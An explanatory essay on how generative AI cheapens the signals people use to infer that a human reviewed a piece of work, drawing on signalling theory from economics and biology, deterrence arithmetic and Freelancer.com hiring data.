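# Signals of human verification when AI output is cheap

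## What it means to show that a human checked the work

People rely on much work that they cannot check, such as a house survey, a translated contract, or the code inside a payment system, largely because they believe a competent person has checked it. Human verification, or human review, means that a competent person examined the substance of a piece of work and judged whether it was right. Outsiders almost never see this happen, so they infer it from signals, which are observable features that usually accompany review, such as careful prose, a signature, or a list of references. People can now use generative AI to produce many of these signals with almost no effort, whether or not anyone has reviewed the work.

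Suppose a purchasing manager receives a forty-page market report from a consultancy. It reads well, has eighty footnotes, discusses the manager's company by name, and ends with the line "reviewed by our team". On its own, that line proves very little, because it would look the same whether someone on the team had traced every footnote, someone had only skimmed the summary, or a template had added the line before anyone opened the file.

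Major professional services firms have already published polished reports with invented sources. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) described a KPMG paper that cited such sources (a hallucination is something an AI model made up). A month later, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reported fake footnotes in PwC's Middle East reports, including a web address that ended in "chatgpt.com". In November, Accenture was accused of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026). A partner may have read these reports for the argument without opening a footnote, so the cases don't show that nobody looked at them. But a famous name on the cover evidently did not guarantee the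 check that a reader would have assumed.

### Four claims that sound like one

A reader can take "reviewed by our team" to mean that a human made the report, that a human was present at some step, that a human examined its substance, or that the report is correct. Each can be true while the others are false.

Whether a human wrote a text is separate from whether a human checked it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, law professor Salomé Viljoen describes how the newspaper chain McClatchy introduced an AI tool that reshapes its journalists' reporting into new articles. Management wanted to run these under the reporters' own bylines, partly because a human name would show "authority" to Google and lift the articles in search results. Some of the journalists responded with a byline strike. Such a byline would mislead readers about who wrote the article, and they still wouldn't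 know whether the named reporter had read it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) deals with the opposite arrangement, in which a model generates university study materials from the course's own documents, a named expert checks them before release, and a label discloses both facts.

Evidence that a person was present doesn't show that they checked the work. A person can open a file, scroll to the end and click "approve" without examining its substance. This is rubber-stamping, and it need not involve bad faith. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an article on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes how reviewers respond when they receive more than they can read. They keep approving work and reporting their usual throughput, so the process looks normal from outside. But they sometimes decide whole batches with little examination, and sometimes go by the applicant's reputation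 or affiliation instead of the content.

The most important claim here is that someone examined the substance of the work, which can be done more or less thoroughly. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes eight levels of verification for research papers and specifies the statement each level can support. At the lowest level, a reader can say only that the paper is relevant to some topic. A step or two higher, someone who has tested one citation or one line of a proof can say "I checked this component". Higher levels involve auditing substantial parts under stated conditions, running the supplied code, reproducing the results with substantially the same data, and replicating the finding with independent evidence. The highest level is successful use by other people. The consultancy's statement would fit nearly any of these levels, so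 the manager would learn much more if the consultancy had to name one.

A check may also cover something other than what the reader cares about. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes this point about research that AI agents produce and software checks: a passing check certifies the artefact, not the author's claim, and no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. Similarly, an office analyst can confirm that every formula in a spreadsheet computes correctly even though the spreadsheet answers the wrong question.

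Human examination is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct work. Diligent reviewers miss errors, and work that nobody reviewed is sometimes right. For some kinds of work, software can now establish correctness without a human reader, as when a proof checker confirms each step of a formal argument. This raises the question of why anyone should still ask for human examination.

### Why readers want the examination

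The most obvious reason to want a human check is that readers who cannot judge a report themselves treat a competent person's check as evidence that the report is right. But if machine checks became more reliable than human ones for some kind of work, a reader who cared only about correctness should prefer the machine check.

Readers also want someone to answer for errors. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI could check its own correctness perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Bichler and Gopal (2026) apply the same idea to academic journals in *Certification under Cheap Generation*. They separate technical validation, which checks whether a paper meets a stated standard of correctness, from endorsement of its significance. They explicitly do not assume that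 human reviewers judge significance better than AI does. In their account, a journal adds a judgement by accountable people under criteria that a scholarly community governs.

However, a firm can pay someone to sign a document without examining it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) lists "liability laundering" as the main risk of work that people value for its accountability, and the phrase fits a signature used only to absorb blame. Even then, a promise to answer for errors is useful, since the victim may receive compensation. But it is evidence of review only if the signer stands to lose enough to make reading the document worthwhile.

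Sometimes people want human attention for its own sake. McGurk and Khachaturov give the example of therapy, where the client is paying for another person who chooses to attend to them. A prisoner who petitions for release may feel the same about the official who decides, and a more accurate algorithm would not obviously make up for nobody having read the petition. People who read a market report have almost no such motive.

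### Whether machine text can be testimony

In 2025, a writer who posts as TsviBT made a blunt version of the accountability argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, published on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots. TsviBT argues that people should not share its text as if someone had written it, because its sentences are "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". In TsviBT's view, the thinking behind a text matters even when two texts are identical, because people interpret and react to words according to the process that produced them. Someone who asserts a thing stakes some reputation on it, so others can keep track of where that person is reliable. The same person can answer follow-up questions, admit which parts were guesses, and change position later.

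Philosophers have argued for something close to this from more careful premises. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) adopt Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons. They argue that a machine cannot testify because nobody can hold it responsible for such a commitment. They compare its output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "red" at red things. An observer may use the parrot as a measuring instrument, but is then responsible for trusting it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI assertion*, on the grounds that anyone who asserts something must be open to sanction by others.

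One commenter on TsviBT's post limited the argument by pointing out that a 2,000-digit counterexample to a famous conjecture loses nothing if a model found it, since anyone can verify it, while a collection of war veterans' first-person accounts becomes worthless if a model made them up. Testimony matters to the extent that readers can't check the work themselves. The manager with eighty footnotes could check them but won't, which makes most professional reports uncomfortably similar to the veterans' accounts.

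The best reply goes further, and holds that a person can adopt a machine's words. LessWrong's moderators drew on the testimony argument in 2026 for a rule, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that text with substantial model involvement must sit in labelled blocks. In the discussion below it Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who uses a model to turn dictated drafts into posts, suggested a declaration instead: "I stand by the content of this piece", as much as if the author had written every word. In principle this seems right. Company directors sign reports that their staff wrote, and nobody calls the signature empty for that reason. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a human who vouches for an output can turn it into something others may rely on, and Butlin and Viebahn discuss "proxy assertions" that AI generates on a person's behalf. TsviBT concedes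 part of the point too, since the objection weakens the more the author reworks the text. (A reviewer who tests every line and finds nothing to change has surely done as much.)

A moderator replied to Nanda that people, including experienced users, had turned out to be surprisingly bad at telling whether they really stand behind AI-generated text. The moderator offered to look at doubtful drafts before publication, in effect to check whether the writer had reviewed them. Adopting AI text as one's own can work, but readers lack a way to tell whether the writer did it carefully. Sparrow and Flenady add that someone who vouches for a machine's output will usually need some way to assess whether the machine is working properly, though a long record of observed reliability may be enough. It may be unjust to hold people to promises about output they had no way to assess.

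### Six types of signal

The signals that people use to infer review fall into six types.

| Type of signal | What an outsider observes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effort | Polish, length, or tailoring to the reader | A cover letter that discusses the employer's latest project |
| Provenance record | Information attached to a file about how, when and with what tools someone made or changed it | The version history of a shared document |
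| Liveness proof | Technical evidence that a living person was present when an action took place | A banking app that asks the customer to turn their head for the camera |
| Accountable attestation | A statement by an identifiable person or body that a review took place | An engineer's signed inspection certificate in a lift |
| Live demonstration of understanding | A person answering unplanned questions about the work | A student defending a thesis |
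| Audited performance | A reviewer's results when someone tests them | An airport screener whose X-ray feed includes planted images of weapons |

Different signals of human verification support different claims. A liveness proof is evidence only that a person was present, so a customer who turned their head for the camera may still not have read the loan agreement. Provenance records, including signed ones that follow the C2PA standard, mostly show where content came from and how it was handled. Only an attestation states that a review happened, and its weight depends on who made it and what they risk. Seeded errors, such as weapons planted in luggage, are inserted on purpose to test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Even so, a baggage screener's score describes how they usually work and doesn't show whether they examined a particular suitcase carefully.

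Visible effort and live demonstration are both forms of what *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls mental proof, an observable act that certifies a fact about someone's mind. In the paper's example, a good apology is specific about what went wrong and whom it hurt, which shows that the offender understands, and it evidently took some trouble, which shows that the offender cares. Effort is convincing only while faking it takes more trouble than it is worth, whereas understanding is convincing because someone without the knowledge would be unlikely to produce the performance. A model can now write the specific, painstaking apology from a one-line request, which weakens both kinds of evidence. Live questioning may be better evidence than a written text because the questioner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, provided the person is answering without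 a model's help.

### What became cheap

Bichler and Gopal list writing, coding, data analysis, routine checks and good presentation of results among the research tasks that take less effort with generative AI. The list is much the same outside research. A report tailored to one client used to show that someone had spent time thinking about that client, and references used to show that someone had at least visited the library. The line "reviewed by our team" was always easy to type, but it used to accompany forty pages that somebody had worked hard on, and readers could rely on that work without realising it.

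Expert attention may not have become less scarce. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that each person's brain has fixed limits, so the supply of human attention hardly grows while the amount to read does. AI can do some of the checking, such as helping with references, which gives a reviewer more time for the argument. But *Verified, not generated* describes verification as labour that relocates work instead of removing it and still needs someone who knows the subject.

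AI has not obviously made liability or reputation easier to fake either. A model can generate a signature, but not a licence that a regulator might revoke or twenty years of satisfied clients. However, only people who get caught are held liable or lose their reputation, and a firm with a lot of reputation to lose may still let invented footnotes through, as the consultancies did.

AI developers who say that humans oversee their systems face the same difficulty. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that is too difficult or too extensive for them to check unaided. Typically a person gets help, for instance from another AI system that criticises the work or breaks it into smaller pieces. An outsider who hears that such a system has "a human in the loop" is in a worse position than the purchasing manager, who could trace the eighty footnotes given a free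 week. Neither the outsider nor the overseer could check this kind of work without help.

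## Formal models of honest signals when imitation is cheap

Economists and biologists have asked since the 1970s why anyone should believe a signal from a sender who would gain by lying. Most of their answers depend on how burdensome the signal is for different senders. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are and judges them by their education. In this model, education distinguishes able applicants only if acquiring it is less of a burden for them than for others, counting money, time and unpleasantness. If the burden were the same for everyone, all applicants would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from their degrees.

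In the simplest version, an applicant either sends the signal or doesn't, and anyone the employer believes gains a benefit B. The signal works when

cost to the honest sender < B < cost to the imitator.

The honest sender then sends the signal and the imitator does not, which economists call a separating outcome. When B exceeds both costs, everyone sends the signal, so it carries no information. This is called a pooling outcome.

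Spence's own example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a set level of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would gain 1 in wages by reaching that level, so they don't try if it is above 1 unit. More productive workers would gain the same amount, but each unit costs them half as much, so they study as long as the level is below 2 units. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. The education may still be a complete waste, because it raises nobody's output in this example. If the less productive group makes up under half the workforce, both groups would do better, after education costs, if everyone were paid the same average wage.

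AI can break the condition, as the example of a tailored job letter shows. For illustration, suppose an able applicant needs 20 minutes to write one, a weak applicant needs two hours, and a serious chance of an interview is worth 90 minutes of either applicant's time. Only the able applicant writes, so the employer can treat a good letter as evidence of ability. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, both write, and an employer who thought that 30% of applicants were able still thinks so after reading the letters. Requiring five letters doesn't help, because they take either applicant five minutes.

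The damage is smaller if AI reduces the time each applicant needs without making the times equal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo consider a tool that halves both times, which would leave the able applicant needing 10 minutes and the weak one an hour. One letter would then no longer separate them if the prize is worth 90 minutes, though it still would if the prize is worth less than an hour. The employer could also restore the original 20 minutes and two hours by asking for two letters.

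Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe signals that work because senders differ in what they stand to gain. A letter might take everyone 20 minutes to write, while a keen applicant would spend up to 90 minutes to get an interview and someone applying everywhere would spend only 10. Only the keen applicant would then write one. If AI cuts the writing time to one minute, both will, so this signal fails too, but it is easier to replace. The employer only wants to know how much the applicant wants the job, so almost any demand on the applicant's time or effort will do, such as having to deliver a form in person. To learn about competence, the employer has to find a task that is still harder for incompetent applicants when they have AI.

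AI can also make messages clearer and so easier to read, a benefit this arithmetic leaves out. Gans (2024) modelled the two effects separately in *How Will Generative AI Impact Communication?* When senders work to make a message easier to absorb and AI reduces that work, more messages get through. Readers gain at first, but they can lose once people with worthless messages also find the work worthwhile. When readers instead rely on glimpses of how much effort went into a message, and AI makes effort harder to see, they only lose. In Gans's worked case, halving the visibility of effort cuts the chance that a reader notices it to a quarter of what it was, because senders also put in less effort. Hiring data is needed to tell which effect is larger in a real market.

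### Only the lie has to be expensive

Biologists faced the same problem in animals. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a handicap that only a male in good condition can bear. Under this view, known as the handicap principle, honest signals must be wasteful. Alan Grafen published an influential mathematical model of the idea in 1990. John Maynard Smith illustrated it more simply with the Sir Philip Sidney game, described in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. In this game, a child can signal that it is in need, and fully honest communication is stable only if the signal itself does the child considerable harm.

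Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that lying must be costly but an honest signal can be free. The version most people probably remember, that honest signals must themselves be costly, is wrong as a general rule. In the paper's toy model, an animal can advertise any level of quality. Advertising up to its true level has no cost, and advertising above it is fatal. Every animal therefore advertises its true quality, and receivers can believe the signal even though no animal bears a cost. Less drastic penalties also work if the cost rises steeply enough around the true level to cancel the gain from exaggerating. The cost at the true level can still be close to zero.

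Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved more generally that the cost of a signal to an honest sender has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can even be negative, so that the signal benefits its sender however the receiver responds. They add that Grafen's model does not really support Zahavi, because it depends on how the cost of a stronger signal differs between senders, and its signals are efficient. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, an experiment with human participants, tested whether costs or trade-offs keep signals honest and, as its title indicates, favoured trade-offs.

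Lachmann and colleagues explain the peacock's expensive tail by what the peahen can check. She cannot verify a male's genetic quality when she chooses, since it shows up much later in her offspring, so the cost has to lie in growing the tail. A male sparrow's black bib indicates fighting ability and costs almost nothing to grow. Other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. (Lachmann and colleagues admit that the sparrow example is somewhat contentious.)

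Polished prose used to be a credible signal because, like the tail, it was hard to produce. A signed statement of review is more like the bib, which is easy to produce but stays credible because receivers punish false signals. Natural selection favours senders who find easier ways to make an equivalent signal, and Lachmann and colleagues point out that a series of such innovations could destroy the signal. Generative AI is such an innovation for prose. Penalties that receivers impose should last longer, since the senders who would like to reduce them don't control them.

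Penalties can also fall on honest senders, because a penalty depends on what the receiver thinks the signal meant. One misread bib can start a damaging fight between two honest birds. Precise signals reduce that risk. A reviewer who signs "I opened all eighty footnotes and confirmed that each source exists" is less likely to be unfairly accused than one who signs "reviewed", and an auditor can tell much more easily whether the longer statement is false.

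### When honesty about a review pays

Spence's applicants differ in ability, which they cannot change by the time they apply, whereas a signer chooses whether to review. In Spence's model, the signal also takes less effort for more able applicants, but an honest signature takes more effort than a false one because the honest signer has to do the review first. The signatures themselves are indistinguishable, so honesty has to depend on what happens to liars afterwards.

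Let r be the cost of a proper review, p the probability that an audit exposes a false claim, and F the penalty. The penalty includes everything the signer then loses, such as fines, future business and perhaps a licence. A client pays B for the document with its signed statement. An honest signer ends up with B − r, while a signer who skips the review ends up, on average, with B − pF. The payment B appears in both, so it drops out, and telling the truth pays when

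pF ≥ r.

If a review costs $200 and an audit exposes 2% of false claims, the penalty F must reach $10,000. If AI then helps the firm produce ten times as many documents while auditors inspect the same number, the chance of exposure falls to 0.2%, and F must reach $100,000. The dollar figures are illustrative, but whenever the chance of exposure falls by some factor, the penalty has to rise by the same factor.

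Other changes move the threshold as well, and one of them helps the reader.

| Illustrative case | Cost of review (r) | Chance of exposure (p) | Smallest sufficient penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | 2% | $10,000 |
| Ten times the output, same number of audits | $200 | 0.2% | $100,000 |
| AI tools make a proper review four times cheaper | $50 | 2% | $2,500 |
| Unreviewed documents contain errors a tenth as often | $200 | 0.2% | $100,000 |

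In the last row, fewer errors in AI drafts make the claim that someone reviewed them less believable. Auditors can rarely see whether a review took place, so they rely on finding mistakes that a review should have caught. If they inspect a fifth of all documents, and one unreviewed document in ten contains a telling mistake, the chance of detecting a skipped review is 2%. If AI drafts improve so that only one in a hundred contains such a mistake, the chance falls to 0.2%. Auditors can get around this by planting errors, which works however good the rest of the draft is.

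The bare condition also assumes that honest reviewers are never punished, but they can be if auditors penalise every missed error. Suppose careful review catches half of the errors. The honest signer then faces a 1% chance of the penalty, compared with the liar's 2%. Only the difference deters lying, so F must double to $20,000. The honest reviewer then expects to lose $200 in penalties as well as doing $200 of work, and won't sign for less than $400. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes can therefore drive away honest reviewers.

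Penalties are also limited, because nobody can lose more than they have and a licence can be revoked only once. A signer who plans to skip a thousand reviews saves $200,000, and with a 2% chance of catching each one, auditors will almost certainly catch at least one. Losing a licence worth $10,000 is just enough to deter a single skipped review, but far too little to deter the whole plan. If the penalty F cannot rise, the number of audits has to grow with output.

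All this concerns someone who could do the review and is tempted to skip it. A seller with no competent reviewer to call on compares lying with staying silent, and silence wins only if pF is at least B. McGurk and Khachaturov model this temptation for goods that carry a "human-made" label. Buyers pay a premium π for the label. An honest producer spends c_H on documenting human origin, and a producer who uses AI and lies about it faces a cost c_A in lost reputation and legal liability. The label separates the two when

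c_A > π > c_H.

This is Spence's condition, with an expected penalty as the imitator's cost. McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to make it harder to meet. They expect the premium to rise as synthetic goods become more common and c_A to fall as fakes improve, which would make forging the label both more tempting and safer. In the earlier terms, a label worth $500 with a 2% chance of exposure needs a penalty of $25,000 to deter forgery. If the premium doubles and the chance of exposure halves, the penalty has to reach $100,000.

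McGurk and Khachaturov also argue that logic partly guarantees the condition, because an AI-made good cannot carry the human-made label without making the label false. This seems to overstate the guarantee. The label is false as soon as the seller prints it, but the seller loses nothing until somebody finds out. Their model, sketched in an appendix, has two types of goods and does not account for detection. They report that human-origin labels raise what buyers will pay in "bounded domains", and they class their claim about workers' bargaining power as under-tested. Their design proposals are more directly useful for human review. They want records of hybrid work to distinguish human authors, human reviewers and the people who bear liability, which would at least clarify what a false label misrepresented.

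### Reviewers who like good writing

Even when the review really happens, what reviewers respond to can be a problem. Bichler and Gopal ask when a journal's endorsement encourages substantive work if AI makes polish easy to produce. In their model, authors divide their effort between presentation and substance, the work that determines what a paper establishes. Human reviewers read imperfectly and may reward both. Bichler and Gopal compare the journal with a platform that runs the same automated validity checks but has no human endorsement.

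Let t be the weight that reviewers give to presentation relative to substance. The journal gets more substantive work out of authors than the platform does only if t stays below a threshold L. In the simplest case

L = κ / ρ,

where κ is the cost of polish and ρ measures how far polishing competes with substance for the author's time. Cheaper polish lowers κ and therefore L. Reviewers with a mild taste for good writing did little harm when good writing was expensive. They can start to do harm without changing at all, because authors can now cheaply supply what impresses them.

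Bichler and Gopal show why sensible reviewers may still care about polish once everybody has it. Among people who write genuine papers, the more capable ones produce more of both substance and polish, so polish is still a clue to substance. Reviewers who are unsure of their own reading do better by using that clue. Under the model's assumptions, they can even give polish more weight as it becomes easier to produce. In one numerical example, with κ at 0.005, reviewers give polish a weight of about 0.28, below the threshold of 0.5, and authors put about 6% more work into substance than they would on the platform. When κ is 0.004, the weight is 0.46, above the threshold of 0.4, and authors put in about 2% less work than on the platform.

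A journal can avoid this by committing in advance to disregard presentation. The commitment becomes more valuable as polish becomes easier to produce, but it makes decisions less accurate because reviewers ignore a real clue to a paper's quality. More careful reading reduces that loss. Bichler and Gopal suggest a review form on which reviewers assess the contribution, its importance and the evidence before making an overall recommendation. If worthless papers are common enough and more polished than the average genuine paper, reviewers should count polish against a paper.

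Bichler and Gopal don't claim that journals typically cross the threshold. Their example requires polish to take far less effort than substance. If AI can polish a paper at the press of a button, polishing no longer takes time away from substance, so ρ falls to zero and this particular harm disappears.

They find a more abrupt danger in the certificate's credibility, which they define as the share of genuine work among everything the journal endorses. Capable authors submit only if the endorsement is credible enough to justify the wait, but its credibility depends on their submitting. In their example, 97% of potential genuine authors submit when worthless papers arrive at 10% of the maximum rate of genuine submissions. The share submitting falls to 73% when worthless papers arrive at 40% of that maximum, and to about 29% at about 68%. With slightly more junk, genuine submissions drop to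 zero. Genuine submissions don't recover when a temporary shock passes, because no author gains by being the first to return.

This loss of credibility occurs only if reviewers endorse some of the junk. If they never do, the endorsement stays credible, but bad papers still lengthen the wait, which drives genuine authors away. Enough bad papers can drive away all of them. The sudden collapse also requires enough junk, and the journal survives in a variant where junk levels off at under a fifth of potential genuine submissions. The model covers one journal and assumes that human reviewers catch no technical flaws beyond those the software catches, which Bichler and Gopal describe as a simplification. They used a proof checker on selected algebraic steps, which supports the algebra but cannot show that editors and authors behave this way.

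### A supervised trial beside the letter

An employer who no longer trusts application letters can ask for evidence that AI is less able to supply. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models able and weak applicants who can write an application, with or without AI, and take a supervised work trial without AI. The employer sees the application but not how the applicant produced it. Both tasks are easier for able applicants than for weak ones, and the difference is greater in the trial, but the trial's length is limited.

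To stand out, an able applicant has to do something that would cost a weak one at least as much as the weak one would gain by passing as able. If that gain is 100 and the longest available trial would cost a weak applicant 60 (illustrative figures again), the written application has to cost them the other 40. Without AI, each page costs the weak applicant 4 and the able one 2, so ten pages are enough, and the able applicant spends 20 on them. AI lowers the cost of a page to 1 for the weak applicant and 0.8 for the able one. Deterring imitation now takes forty pages, which cost the able applicant 32. The employer can still tell the two apart, but the able applicant is worse off. Vaccari shows that profitable AI assistance can reduce overall welfare in this way even when ability remains fully visible.

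Separation can also break down, partly because providers charge by subscription. AI saves weak applicants more effort, so subscribing becomes worthwhile for them at a lower standard of writing. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can then improve a letter with less effort than an able applicant who still writes by hand. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't show ability, and a convincingly better one may take more effort than recognition is worth. If so, the able applicant sends the same letter as everyone else.

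Longer trials eventually solve the problem. Once the trial alone would cost a weak applicant the full 100, able applicants can prove themselves with no extra writing. On the way there, though, Vaccari constructs a case in which more verification leaves the employer knowing less. With no trial available, the AI provider sells to able applicants, who successfully stand out. With a trial that supplies 90% of the necessary deterrence, that business shrinks, and the provider earns more by selling to weak applicants instead. Everyone then takes the full trial and sends the same letter, and the employer learns nothing. (In this case 95% of applicants are able, so a weak one gains a lot by blending in.)

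Vaccari proves that supervised trials can backfire, at chosen parameters and with a single AI provider that can redesign and reprice its product. This does not show that they usually do. The model also assumes that supervision keeps AI out of the trial, and it concerns a fixed ability, so a good result would not show that the applicant had reviewed any particular document.

Vaccari's paper ends with its own attestation that the author used ChatGPT for research assistance and language editing, then "reviewed and revised all content", and takes full responsibility for it. There is no reason to doubt this, but a reader who wanted to apply pF ≥ r to it would have to estimate the value of an economist's reputation and the chance that anyone would find an unreviewed mistake in more than forty pages of appendix.

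### Acts that require knowledge

A trial may also work because people without the knowledge cannot pass it with reasonable effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat this as the second mechanism behind mental proof, alongside demanding effort. They model it on the cryptographic proof of knowledge, in which one party convinces another that they know something, often without revealing what it is. The procedure must be complete, meaning that someone with the knowledge can always convince the questioner, and valid, meaning that someone without it almost never can.

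Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that generative AI undermines validity, because a well-written prompt can stand in for much of the underlying ability. In a hypothetical case, half of the people who sign a report have read it. Readers answer a pointed question about it correctly 90% of the time, and non-readers 10% of the time. One correct answer raises the questioner's confidence that the signer read the report from 50% to 90%, and three correct answers raise it to 99.9%. If non-readers use a model that answers correctly 80% of the time, one correct answer raises confidence to only 53%, and three raise it to 59%.

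Even 59% is an optimistic estimate. Repeated questioning works in cryptography because someone who doesn't know the secret has an independent chance of failing each round. A model that can answer one question about a document can probably answer the next, so extra questions add less than the calculation assumes. The questioner would learn more by ensuring that the person answering has no access to a model.

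AI may make such tests more complete but less valid. A reviewer who fully understands a contract but writes poor English can use a model to explain what they found, and a fair questioner should want that. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the losses to fall mostly on people outside trusted networks and formal institutions. If careful analysis no longer impresses anyone, a senior partner can still rely on their reputation, but a newcomer may have nothing else to show.

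### Values that the models leave open

These models can't be used to determine whether a particular signature is credible, because that depends on the values of p, F and r, which the papers don't measure. With a $200 review and a $10,000 penalty, lying costs more on average than doing the review if auditors expose 3% of false claims, but less if they expose 1%. An outsider would struggle to tell which rate applies.

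The chance of exposure is the hardest to learn, since a list of exposed false claims leaves out those that nobody exposed. Auditors could estimate it by planting errors or re-examining a random sample, if the signers let them. A firm can estimate the cost of review by timing its reviewers, but its records would mix real reviews with rubber-stamped ones and so understate the cost of proper review. Courts and regulators publish some penalties, but the loss of future clients is mostly invisible.

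Signers also act on what they believe the values to be. A firm that has never heard of anyone losing a licence for signing a report without reading it may behave as if F were close to zero, whatever the rules provide.

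## Hiring and publishing data from before and after language models

On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for remote work, an employer posts a small job such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The two have almost never worked together before, so a proposal tailored to the job used to be a clue to who would do it well. In April 2023 the platform gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who used it. The platform's records therefore show how employers in a real market treated a signal of effort before and after it became easy to produce.

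Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, obtained these records for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, along with 2.7 million applications. All the jobs had fixed prices, with budgets between $30 and $250. The data covers periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, each worth up to two points. Five questions asked about engagement with the particular job, such as whether the freelancer seemed to have read the post and understood the task's complexity. The other four covered things a freelancer could reuse in any proposal, such as correct English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer got no points on them. The final score ran from 0 to 18. In a small test, the model's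 grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Even this small effort was valuable to employers. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers were willing to pay more for the job-specific part of the score, but not detectably more for the generic part. The same freelancer scored higher on proposals they spent more time on. Among freelancers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star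 rating, largely because higher scores reflected more time spent on the proposal.

By spring 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $14.85. Scores had become more spread out, and the effect of a single point had fallen by almost two-thirds. Proposals from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI tool's proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star result almost as strongly as before, but a high score no longer did. Diligent freelancers apparently still did better work, but employers had lost one way to recognise them.

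The timing fits this explanation. Before ChatGPT's release, three extra points raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The effect began to shrink after the release and fell to about 10% once the platform had its own tool. The job-completion results are less certain, because they cover only freelancers who were hired, and only 1,659 of them in the later period.

### A simulated market without proposals

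Over the same period, applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63 on average, and AI may have changed which tasks employers outsourced. To separate the loss of the signal from these other changes, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations about how people choose that researchers fit to data and then use to simulate a different situation. Freelancers in the model choose a price and an amount of effort, and effort is easier for more able freelancers, as in Spence's model. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without informative proposals.

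In the simulation, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics, such as reputation and country, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers have little other information about it. They choose more on price, which puts abler freelancers at a disadvantage because their costs tend to be somewhat higher. Average winning bids fall by 5%. Freelancers as a group lose 4% of their surplus (what they gain from the market after costs), while employers' surplus stays about the same because they pay less but get worse work.

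These changes in hiring come from a model, not from observed hires. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from how freelancers chose their prices and effort, so a brilliant programmer who hated writing proposals would count as less able. The model also implies that over a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired, probably because it leaves out the value of a first job in building a reputation. And it removes the signal completely, although real employers in 2024 still gave it some weight. The direction of the effect seems believable, since the observed data show that tailoring used to predict good work, but the 19% and 14% figures are much less certain.

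### The same tool, measured another way

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same tool using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. They measured tailoring more crudely, by how much the important words in a cover letter overlapped with those in the job post. Because only members on certain plans had the tool, the researchers could compare freelancers with and without access. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access helped weaker writers most.

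After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit too. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs, perhaps because they knew the applicants well enough to notice the change. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, in the prices freelancers asked or in what they were paid. This doesn't fit well with the simulated 5% fall in winning bids, though five months may be too short for prices to adjust.

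The platform also recorded the time between generating a letter and sending it, which is a rough measure of human review. Most freelancers sent the AI draft with little or no editing. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Employers couldn't see the editing time, so they may have responded to the changes in the letter, or freelancers may have edited most carefully when they already suited the job. The recorded time may also include breaks.

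### When AI makes screening more accurate

Giving applicants AI does not necessarily make evaluators worse at judging them. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models a pitch whose quality depends on the sender's effort and expertise, the boost they get from AI, and chance. The evaluator wants to judge only expertise. Suppose experts' pitches score 7 without AI and novices' score 4. If AI adds one point for experts and three for novices, the gap shrinks from three points to one. If it adds three for experts and one for novices, the gap grows to five.

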